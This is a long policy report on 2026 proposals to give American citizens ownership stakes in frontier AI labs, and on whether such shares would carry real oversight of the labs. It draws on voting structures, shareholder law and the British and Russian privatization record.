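# Mass citizen ownership of AI labs: public oversight or renewed concentration of control

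## The proposals to give citizens a stake in AI companies

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually taken to be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. During 2026, politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, along with several of the companies, proposed that ordinary Americans should own part of these businesses. The sponsors disagree on how large the public's stake should be, who should hold it, and whether it should bring any say over what the labs build and release.

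A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its owner is entitled to part of any profit the company pays out (a dividend), gains or loses as the share price moves, and can usually vote at shareholders' meetings. Each share usually carries one vote, though a company may issue some classes of stock with ten votes per share and others with none. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and has the final say on large decisions. So a shareholder who wants a lab to hold back a new model does not vote on that directly, but has to help elect directors who will order the delay or make the current directors fear losing their seats.

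### Four ways to hand out the stake

The simplest design gives each citizen shares in their own name, which they can vote and sell. It has the weakest backing of the four. Trump came close to it when he spoke of "pieces" of the companies going to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", but he then talked about sending people dividends. The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is exploring compulsory grants of equity to workers who lose their jobs to AI. That is the closest thing to a government plan for individually owned shares. In an op-ed for The Information, the investor Scott Stanford complained that the leading proposals all leave the equity in a government account, and that none explains how a person would earn a stake, hold it or receive money from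 it.

Locked personal accounts are further along because they already exist and have been promised shares. *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) reports that on October 19, 2026, Elon Musk promised "one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America". SpaceX, the rocket company, absorbed xAI earlier in the year, so its shareholders now own part of a frontier AI lab as well as a launch business. The shares will go into Trump Accounts, tax-favoured investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Before the accounts formally opened on July 4, 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced in *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* that donors could give listed stock to them. It issued the detailed rules in September. Families cannot refuse the gift. With a few narrow exceptions, the stock stays locked for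 five years, or until December of the year the child turns 17 if that is sooner. Treasury explains that donors hope the wait will make families "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation".

On November 25 the promise doubled to two shares for every active Trump Account. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) reports that SpaceX will issue one new share per account and Musk will match it from his own holdings. With nearly 70 million accounts open, the shares would be worth almost $18 billion, or about $255 a child, though SpaceX has not decided whether accounts that no parent has claimed will count. In the meantime, families bear the risk of a falling share price. SpaceX closed at $146.03 on October 16 and at $127.44 on November 25, a fall of about 13% in under six weeks.

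The 140 million donated shares are roughly 1% of SpaceX, which had about 13.6 billion shares in October. They carry only about 0.2% of the votes, because they have one vote each while another class has ten. Musk controls about 82% of the votes. He has since said that he will donate another share to every child each year, and each round of 70 million shares would give the children about another 0.1% of the votes.

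In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, the technology investor Sarah Cannon (2026) proposed a version for adults. Each "Innovation Account" would start with $1,000 or $5,000 in an index fund of technology stocks. A private manager would invest the money under government supervision, and holders could cash out their gains about every two years. Cannon estimated that a $1,000 account for every American over 18 would cost roughly $270 billion and suggested starting with a $5 billion pilot for a million people. Holders would own shares of a fund spread across the whole index rather than a direct stake in an AI lab.

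A state-run public fund holds the shares for everybody and casts the votes itself. Senator Sanders of Vermont wrote the most detailed plan for one, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026 as S. 4825. The bill imposes a tax payable only in stock, under which each covered company must issue new shares until the government holds 50% of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, and an investor who had owned a tenth of the company would then own a twentieth. The new shares must match the old ones class by class, so the government would get half of the ten-vote shares as well as half of the ordinary ones. If the bill applied to SpaceX in its current form, Musk's share of the votes would fall from 82% to 41%. However, any company that mixes AI with other work, including SpaceX, would first have to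 split off its AI business, and the tax would fall only on the new AI company.

The bill extends well beyond the labs to any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services (developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train), AI data centers, the chips and equipment that fill them, or advanced robotics. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders valued the fund at $7 trillion and promised that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. That dividend would total $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of some 340 million people, and the stake itself would be worth about $20,000 per person. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill lapses when that Congress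 ends in January 2027, after which Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper that proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the paper as a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). By July Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, as Moon (2026) noted in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, citing the Financial Times. It is hard to tell how firm that offer was. The policy blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, pointed to a later press report that Altman had privately denied any such plan. Trump answered "I might" when *TIME* asked him in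 October about a government share in the labs.

Finally, a company can set up the fund itself, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the current example. No law requires such a gift, and the company writes the fund's rules.

### Control or money

Only Sanders clearly promises control. Under his bill, a seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and put its own representatives on each company's board. Half of the votes is enough to block anything that needs a majority, but not to pass something if the other half is united against it. Before the bill came out, Sanders promised the public equal representation on every board in a *New York Times* op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, whereas the bill gives the fund only as many seats as its shares can win.

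Anthropic has suggested that a sovereign wealth fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth, a line quoted in the findings of Sanders's bill. But the company has said that it is not in talks with the administration about handing equity to the government. OpenAI and Trump instead talk about growth and dividends, and Cannon's case rests on investment returns. Musk's gift does include votes, but 0.2% of them is too few to overrule him.

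There is a reasonable argument for giving citizens a share of the income from AI, whether or not they get any control. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can do all essential work. Machines such as computers and robots become the scarce input, the share of income that goes to their owners climbs towards 100%, and wages stop being most people's main source of income. The paper cites an estimate that the Gini coefficient for American stock ownership is already above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that one person owns everything. It concludes that only policies aimed at the ownership of capital, or at the income from it, will do much about inequality. But a tax on capital that pays for a basic income also works in the model, so giving citizens voting shares needs a further justification.

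Sanders justifies his proposal by arguing that AI is a public resource. He says the labs trained their models on books, journalism, code and conversations that humanity wrote, mostly without asking or paying, so the public should own the results. And because AI could do enormous harm, he thinks the people it might harm should be able to block dangerous decisions instead of leaving those decisions to a few billionaires.

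Cameron objects that a government can use its shares to steer the labs or spend the proceeds on the public, but can't keep doing both, because technology companies pay tiny dividends and raising substantial cash means selling shares and losing their votes. The bill doesn't forbid selling shares, but it provides that no payment shall require the fund to sell stock, which leaves the source of a 5% payout unclear. This is a serious problem for the $1,000 cheque but less of one for the votes, since a fund that pays out very little can hold its shares forever. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge raised a concern closer to safety, that a government owning half of a lab would lose money by regulating it strictly, and so might regulate less. American Action Forum objected that Congress would override company bylaws and the board or shareholder approval that a new share issue normally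 needs.

The public still seems to like the idea. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported requiring AI companies to transfer half of their shares to a sovereign wealth fund held for the public, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that July. Stanciuc also listed the wording of survey questions among the reasons for caution. CSAIP, a group that combines polling with policy design, presented 56,000 people with 79 economic policies for AI, along with arguments for and against, and warned in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) that "all popularity is relative". Support for the transfer also doesn't show how people want the fund to use its votes, since the 69% could include both people who want a payout and people who want to halt training.

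### The nearest precedents

Governments have distributed shares in large companies to millions of people before, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, in two main ways.

Voucher privatization gives citizens free or nearly free coupons that they exchange for shares in state companies. Czechoslovakia began in 1992, when adults paid a small fee for a book of points and bid the points for shares over several rounds. Russia started the same year and gave every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Russians could exchange the voucher for shares at an auction, sell it for cash, or hand it to a privatization fund, an investment company that collected vouchers and held the shares on people's behalf. Reformers used vouchers because they wanted to move thousands of companies out of the state's hands quickly, before anyone could reverse the decision, and because citizens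 who had lived under communism had no savings to buy the companies with.

Share-issue privatization means selling a state company's shares to the public on the stock market, often with a discount for small buyers. Britain set the pattern in November 1984, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold just over half of British Telecom and offered small investors bonus shares or money off their telephone bills. It sold British Gas in 1986 with a national advertising campaign. Both companies were profitable, and buyers paid for their shares.

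Both kinds of sale are the closest available evidence on what happens after citizens receive shares. In both, a great many people with no investing experience suddenly held voting shares, and decades of records show where those shares went. The match is imperfect, but the differences should help citizen-owners now. Many of the voucher companies were insolvent or heading toward insolvency, and they traded on new stock markets in countries where cheated shareholders had little hope in court. The labs are immensely valuable. SpaceX already trades on an exchange, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to. American courts hear shareholders' complaints every week, and an American family is less likely than a Russian one in 1993 to need to sell its shares quickly for cash.

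One difference makes it harder to give citizens votes in an AI lab than in a Russian factory. The Russian state owned the factories outright, so it had all the votes to give away, while a lab's founders and early investors hold the votes and have good reason to keep them. Britain is closer to the United States in wealth and law, so it is a useful check on the other cases. If the same failure occurred in both Britain and Russia, American courts are unlikely to fix it.

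### What would count as success

In this report, oversight means the power of owners to change a specific, identifiable safety decision against management's wishes, such as whether to release a model, pause training, or let outside testers in. For instance, Trump signed an executive order asking labs to submit their most capable models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary. If a lab declined and its shareholders then elected directors who let the testers in, that would be oversight. It would not be oversight if management changed its own mind, or if it published a statement about listening to shareholders and released the model on schedule. The test is strict because a looser one would credit owners with sensible things a lab was going to do anyway.

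Reconcentration is the return of voting control to a few holders after shares were spread widely. It can be measured by the largest holders' share of the votes and the number of years they took to reach it. For example, an observer can add up the votes of the five largest holders on the day citizens receive their shares and every year after that. This measure assumes that control was initially spread out, which would not be true at SpaceX, where one man would hold about 82% of the votes both before and after citizens received shares.

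For a citizen's share to turn into oversight, five things must all be true:

1. The shares carry enough votes to elect directors, or at least to block what the directors want.
2. Citizens keep the shares, or keep the votes if they sell.
3. Somebody casts the votes with care, whether the citizens themselves or an agent who follows their wishes.
4. The company goes on owning its models, chips and profits. If insiders move these to a firm of their own, the citizens are left voting over a shell.
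5. The owners want caution even when caution costs them money.

A proposal has to meet all of these conditions. The lock on Trump Accounts secures the second for at most five years and doesn't help meet the first. Sanders's fund would meet the first two by law, but the rest would depend on seven commissioners.

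## What votes a citizen's share would carry at a frontier lab

Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, puts the board of directors in charge, and the board leaves the chief executive and staff to decide how to train a model, which tests it must pass and when customers get it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how this works at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where a group of trustees picks most of the directors. Even those trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, and they can influence a release only by choosing directors and giving advice.

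Besides voting for directors, small holders can sue them or put a resolution to the annual meeting, but neither gets them very far.

### Suing the directors

The business judgment rule makes it hard for shareholders to win a lawsuit over a bad decision. Judges presume that directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome were acting for the good of the company, and won't replace the directors' judgment with their own. If a board read test results showing that a new model helps amateurs break into computer networks, discussed them for an afternoon and voted to release it anyway, a shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose. The rule would also protect a board that held the model back for a year and gave up billions in sales.

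Courts are harder on boards that make no effort to monitor risks. In 2015 listeria in ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019 because the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Directors of a lab who never asked for safety tests might face a similar suit, but only after harm had occurred. A safety committee that met and kept minutes would probably be a good enough defence.

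The law also limits how far an ordinary company's majority owners can put a mission ahead of profit. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment firm, uses the classified-ads site Craigslist to illustrate why a company might want a different legal form. Craigslist's founders wanted to keep the site mostly free, and they adopted a takeover defence to stop eBay, which owned about 28%, from turning it towards profit. A Delaware court struck the defence down in 2010, even though the founders owned most of the shares, because they had told the court openly that they were putting a mission ahead of shareholder value.

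A public benefit corporation, the form that both Anthropic and OpenAI now use, removes that problem. Its charter names a public benefit, and its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 account of its governance that the form legally allows directors to be cautious but doesn't make them answerable to the public. Shareholders still elect the board, and they can drop the public-benefit status by a simple majority, though Delaware law requires the board to propose the change first.

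Shareholders can sue a listed public benefit corporation for neglecting this balancing duty if together they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026, $2 million is about 22,500 shares, which 2,000 citizens could hold with roughly $1,000 of stock each. But directors satisfy the duty if they were informed and disinterested and some sensible person would approve their decision. The board that read the test results and released the model would probably meet that standard.

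Citizens who own SpaceX shares could find it harder to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, to bring such suits. The 140 million shares promised to children come to about 1%, so if SpaceX adopted the 3% minimum, all 70 million families together would own too little to sue.

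### Resolutions are requests

A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule lets a shareholder ask for a resolution to go on the ballot at the annual meeting. Since 2020, the shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two, or $25,000 for one. Holders may not combine their stakes to qualify, so even a million children with $255 of SpaceX stock each could not propose a resolution together.

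A company may also leave out shareholder proposals that concern its ordinary business. Choosing when to release a product very likely counts as ordinary business, so proposers usually ask for a report on a wider social question instead. They phrase the resolution as a request because state law gives the board authority to manage the company. The board can ignore such a request even if it wins 90% of the vote, although directors at a company without a controlling owner might then worry about losing their seats.

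The rules have since become less favorable to proposers. In February 2025 SEC staff made it easier for companies to exclude a proposal by asking whether its subject matters to the particular company instead of to society. That October the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that Delaware law may give shareholders no right to bring non-binding proposals. In November the staff announced that they would stop ruling on most disputes over exclusion for the season running to September 2026. A company with a reason to exclude a proposal could notify the SEC and leave it out, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to go to court. Texas now lets its listed companies require a proposer to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares.

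Shareholders at four of the largest AI developers voted on AI resolutions in 2024. At Meta in May, about 17% of the votes backed a request for a report on misinformation from generative AI, and a similar request at Alphabet, Google's parent, got about 18% in June. About 10% of the votes at Amazon favoured a new board committee on AI. Support was highest at Microsoft that December, where about 36% of the votes backed a report on how the company obtains its training data.

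The totals at Meta and Alphabet understate support among other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes, and management opposed the request. Everyone else therefore cast at most 39% of the votes, and at least 43% of those were in favour. At Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a little over half of the votes, the same calculation gives at least 36%. Amazon and Microsoft have no such controlling owner, but the resolutions there also failed, with 10% support at Amazon. So the founders' extra votes are not the only obstacle.

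All four resolutions asked for a report or a committee, and none asked a company to delay a model, so even a win would have fallen well short of oversight. Meanwhile, Google's managers kept changing safety policy without a shareholder vote. In February 2025, for example, they dropped a published pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and its prospectus is the most exact source on how many votes a citizen's share would carry. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, sets out five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N, held mainly by business partners, has the same claim on profits but almost no votes. Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which has no economic value and carries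 votes only on limited matters. Classes F and T consist of a single share each, also without economic value. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the Class F share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the Class T share.

The Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on anything that goes to shareholders generally, and all the Class A shares divide the other 49.9%. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't change those percentages. According to Zinner's (2026) reading of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trustees elect the other four, one of whom needs a further approval. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no founder can use the Class F share alone, but any four of the seven founders can direct its vote.

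If the public owned half of all Class A shares and every citizen voted the same way, they would have 24.95% of the general vote (half of 49.9%), and the founders' 50.1% would still fill all three seats. Even cumulative voting, which is meant to protect minorities by letting shareholders put all their votes on one candidate, would not guarantee the citizens a seat. A group needs more than 25% of the vote to be sure of one of three seats, and they would fall 0.05 percentage points short. Buyers of Class A stock will generally not change the result however they vote, according to a passage from Anthropic's filing quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

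Citizen shareholders would be in a slightly worse position than this, because the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares in total. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company, Google 13.4%, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund another 5%, all as Class N. That leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares, so the founders hold around 15% of the class, which adds about 7 points to their 50.1%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so doesn't reduce the Class F vote.

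Half of the Class A stock would cost up to $500 billion at the November 20 price and would elect no directors. Investors in the public offering paid roughly $94 billion and now hold about 5% of the general vote between them. The citizens' share could also be diluted, because Class N shares generally convert to Class A when a partner sells them to an outsider. If Amazon sold its whole holding and the citizens bought none of it, their half of Class A would fall to about 41%, and their general vote would fall from 25% to about 20%.

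Citizens could decide a vote if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes are then generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so citizens with just over half of Class A would determine the outcome. But the seven founders can deadlock only if someone abstains, a departure leaves an even number, or they are choosing among several candidates. Even then, citizens would decide only three board seats, since the trustees pick the other four.

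The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. Citizens with a majority of Class A could then fill the three seats, but not all at once. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election each year. Companies once favoured this arrangement to prevent takeovers, but most large ones have since abandoned it.

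Sanders's bill would carry much more voting power than a gift of ordinary stock, because it requires new shares of every class. Read literally, it would give the government a second Class F share and a second Class T share. Half of the Class F vote (25.05%) and half of the Class A vote (24.95%) would add up to exactly half of the general vote. The government and the trust would also have equal votes for the other four seats. If they disagreed, neither could elect anyone, and under Delaware law the sitting directors would stay. The public fund could therefore block new directors but not install its own.

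### The trust as a substitute for owners

Anthropic's founders designed this structure to keep shareholders from running the company. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put shareholders' money first. Anthropic reasoned that this works badly when a company can hurt people who never deal with it, and that AI might hurt a great many. So the founders gave most of the board to people who would gain nothing from a higher share price, and who could ensure that managers evaluated new models for catastrophic risks before rushing to release them. This reasoning contradicts the claim that citizen-owners would make a lab safer, unless citizens want something different from other shareholders.

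The trust now has four trustees and one empty seat. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who is the trust's chair; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, which are renewable without limit. Citizens have no say in these appointments, whatever shares they own.

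It is hard to judge how independent the trustees would be in a real conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal story, says the trust can stop company decisions. According to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no daily authority, so it could block a decision only through the directors it elects or by threatening to replace them. Those directors have not always had a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trustees' four board seats was vacant in early October. Jay Kreps had resigned from it in May. The vacancy left three of the trustees' directors facing three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties.

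People other than the trustees can also dismantle the trust. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) called the provision a kill switch. After reading the October prospectus, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, citizens couldn't save the trust by voting against its removal. If removal instead required, say, 80% of the general vote, their 25% would be enough to block it.

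Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees are much of a safety check. To him the trust looks like a body for good governance, whose members know more about institutions than about AI. The trustees could still matter a great deal, since a director who wants outside testers or a delay needs the support of three colleagues, and the trustees can elect them. But that oversight would come from four directors elected only by the trust.

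### Who elects the board at the other labs

OpenAI gives ordinary shareholders even less say. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which started with about 26% of the shares, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. A Foundation safety committee can stop a release, and on safety questions the directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests. Citizens who bought OpenAI stock at a listing would have a claim on its profits but no vote on who sits on the board. In June 2026, with a listing expected, a critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune that he could imagine the company asking the attorneys general to loosen its agreement with them if investors balked at the price.

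| Lab | Who elects the board | When ordinary one-vote shares would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trustees elect four directors, the founders' share three | The founders deadlock, or five of them leave; three seats at most |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation elects all | Never |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk, with about 82% of the votes | Musk gives up most of his votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Zuckerberg gives up part of his votes |
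| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a little over half between them | Page and Brin disagree |

Alphabet is the lab where citizens come closest to having a voice, because neither founder alone holds a majority of the votes. It is also where they could most easily get non-voting shares. Alphabet's listed voting and non-voting shares trade at similar prices, and a donor who wanted to keep control would naturally give away the non-voting ones.

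These arrangements are becoming more common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed slightly. These figures explain why investors accept founder control, but they don't prove that it helps, because strong companies may be better able to demand these terms. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' new powers. The structure was in place by November.

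### What happened when a board did say no

Formal power over a lab has already failed once. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No investor had a vote on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, so the directors had the formal power to make their decision stand.

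The directors who removed Altman lost the dispute in four days. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman came back and most of those directors left, as Stokel-Walker recalled on the third anniversary in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

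Employees and investors with a financial stake in OpenAI took Altman's side, partly because of money. Employees held rights to a share of the company's profits and were about to sell some of them to investors, in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. A collapse would have made those rights nearly worthless. Many employees were also loyal to Altman, and because the directors never told them in any detail what he had done, they had little reason to give up their savings over it. Investors had invested billions in a company that was about to lose most of its staff.

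There is little evidence that safety lost to money in OpenAI's 2023 dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman. The independent review that OpenAI commissioned attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. The episode does show that a board's legal power depends on the people who could leave. A citizen-elected board at a lab would face the same threat from its engineers, who could resign over a weekend, while citizens would have to wait until the next annual meeting to use their own leverage.

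### Yearly votes and decisions that take days

Shareholders normally vote once a year. A safety decision can arise at any time, and under Trump's voluntary testing order a lab has at most 30 days between submitting a model and releasing it. The chance that an annual meeting falls within that window is about one in twelve. Even if it did, a resolution about the model would be too late, because the company must receive proposals more than five months before the vote. Shareholders can force a special meeting only if the company's charter or bylaws allow it, and a controlling founder could outvote them there too.

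Annual elections give shareholders more influence over lasting policies than over single releases. A lab's policy on letting outside testers in before every release, or on publishing the conditions under which it would stop training, lasts for years. Shareholders who could elect directors might change such a policy in one or two meetings, and managers might change it first to avoid a fight. If shareholders objected to a single release, the most they could do is vote against the directors afterwards.

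Shareholders would also vote without seeing the confidential test results that managers use to decide on a release, some of which describe exactly how a model could help someone build a weapon. SEC rules bar a company from privately giving important unpublished information to shareholders who may trade on it, unless they agree to keep it secret. Secrecy agreements might work with ten large investors, but not with 70 million families. Delaware lets shareholders demand to inspect company records for a proper purpose, but since 2025 the law has mostly limited them to formal documents such as board minutes, and a contested demand can take months in court.

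Directors do see the evidence. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A director elected by citizens could join such a committee and argue for delaying a model before its release. But directors have to keep what they learn confidential, so citizens couldn't find out whether their director had argued for caution. They would learn of the decision when the model went on sale, and at the next election they would have to judge that decision by whatever the lab had chosen to publish.

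## How quickly citizens sell their shares

A citizen who sells a share also gives up its vote. Britain sold British Airways to the public in February 1987, and about 1.2 million people became shareholders. By May 1993 only 250,000 remained. Most other companies sold or given away to the public in that period also lost their small owners, some within months and others over a decade or more.

### Why people sell

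A household that receives shares in a single company is often better off selling them. Someone who owes $2,000 on a credit card at 20% interest saves $400 a year by selling stock to pay off the debt, and few stocks reliably return 20% a year.

Holding one stock is also risky. Megginson and Boutchkova (2000), in *The Impact of Privatisation on Capital Market Development and Individual Share Ownership*, noted that small investors in privatizations generally own no other stock. Survey figures in Hansard's *Share Ownership* (1992), part of the official record of the British Parliament, show that a quarter of British adults owned shares in 1991, but 5% of adults owned only privatization shares and another 4% owned only shares in Abbey National, a former mutual lender. A sensible financial adviser would tell such people to sell and buy a fund that spreads their money over hundreds of companies.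 The fund may well hold the same stock, in which case they would keep a small share of the profits but the fund's manager would get the vote.

Others sell because they don't believe the shares will ever pay. About 30% of Russians sold their privatization vouchers for cash because they had no faith in the scheme, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*.

A low offer price also tempts citizens to sell quickly. Governments that want a popular sale tend to set the price low, and Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, cites an average discount of about 34% across 630 privatization offerings. A buyer who pays $66 for stock that trades at $100 the next day can sell at once for a $34 profit or hold the stock and risk losing that gain, while a citizen who got the same stock for free can sell it for a $100 profit.

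Finally, some buyers want the votes and will pay extra for them. Suppose a company has a billion shares trading at $100, and its founder needs 90 million more for a majority. If that majority is worth $1.8 billion to him, he can offer up to $20 a share above the market price. A citizen with a hundred votes will almost never change a result, so she loses almost no influence by selling. Because other citizens are in the same position, together they can sell control of the company for a premium of a few dollars a share.

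### A rule of thumb for the rate of exit

Megginson and Boutchkova counted registered shareholders for up to seven years after governments sold companies on the stock market. In offers that started with very many shareholders, the number fell by about a third within five years.

When the same fraction r of the remaining holders leaves each year, N₀(1 − r)ᵗ of the original N₀ holders remain after t years. If a third leave in five years, then (1 − r)⁵ = 2/3, so r is about 0.08. At that rate, half have left after eight or nine years and three-quarters after about 17.

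The five-year figure is an estimate from patchy data. The sample is 47 offers with more than 250,000 initial holders in the paper's abstract but 39 offers with more than 100,000 in its main text. The researchers had enough data to test only the first year's fall, which was statistically significant. In offers that started with fewer than 100,000 holders, the number of holders didn't fall and may have grown.

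Some decline is also normal at any company with a very large number of shareholders. Among comparable companies that were not privatizations, those with more than 250,000 shareholders lost over 20% of them in about a decade, roughly a third of the rate at privatized companies. There were too few of these non-privatized companies for a statistical test.

The number of shareholders is an imperfect measure of control. It doesn't change when one small investor sells to another, so more than a third of the original buyers have probably sold all their shares. But if the people who sell first own the fewest shares, citizens lose votes more slowly than the number of shareholders falls.

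### Britain's small shareholders

British ministers wanted a nation of shareholders, and members of Parliament repeatedly asked how many people had kept their shares. About 2.15 million people received shares in the British Telecom (BT) offer of November 1984. Hansard's *British Telecom Shares* (1985) reports that about 400,000 of them had sold by the following spring, so 81% had kept their shares for roughly five months. By the end of May, the register had fallen to 1.69 million shareholders (Hansard, 1985).

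British Gas lost shareholders faster at first. The number fell 30%, from 4.4 million after the sale in December 1986 to about 3.1 million by the end of April 1987. The decline then slowed to about 7% a year, close to the international rule of thumb, and just over 2 million shareholders remained at the end of 1992.

Several other companies did worse. The figures below come from Hansard's *Privatised Companies*, a table the Treasury gave Parliament with counts up to December 1993. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

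| Company | Sold | Holders at sale | Later count | Share left | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Gas | Dec 1986 | 4,407,000 | 2,037,000 (Dec 1992) | 46% | 12% |
| British Airways | Feb 1987 | 1,200,000 | 252,000 (May 1993) | 21% | 22% |
| Rolls-Royce | May 1987 | 1,989,000 | 564,000 (Dec 1992) | 28% | 20% |
| BAA (airports) | Jul 1987 | 2,188,000 | 562,000 (May 1993) | 26% | 21% |
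| British Steel | Dec 1988 | 651,000 | 252,000 (Dec 1993) | 39% | 17% |

The number of shareholdings in the regional electricity companies fell by two-thirds in 20 months, from 8.86 million in December 1990 to just under 3 million in August 1992, counting a person once for each company whose shares they held. The number of BT shareholders grew to 3.37 million by November 1993, but only because the government had sold two more large blocks of BT stock since 1984. Because that total includes the new buyers, it doesn't show how many of the 1984 buyers had kept their shares.

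If 30% of holders sell in the first six months and 8% of the remainder sell each year after that, half will have sold in about four and a half years, compared with eight or nine without the early rush. At British Airways' average rate, half would sell in less than three years.

The five-year lock on the SpaceX shares that Elon Musk has promised to American children would delay any rush to sell. Once it expired, a large block of stock would become saleable on each anniversary of a donation. Judging by Britain's experience, a fifth to a third of the owners might sell within months.

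The number of adults in Britain who owned shares rose from fewer than 3 million in 1979 to more than 11 million in 1991, according to Hansard (1992). But individuals' share of the market by value kept falling. It was 54% in 1963, according to *Ownership of UK quoted shares* (2022) from the Office for National Statistics, and 28.2% in 1981, according to Hansard (1990). City AM's *Shareholding slumps among UK individuals* reports that it was 20.6% in 1989, at the peak of the privatization programme, and 10.2% in 2008. Millions of people held a few hundred pounds of shares each, but their combined holdings were small compared with those of the pension funds, insurers and foreign investors who were buying at the same time.

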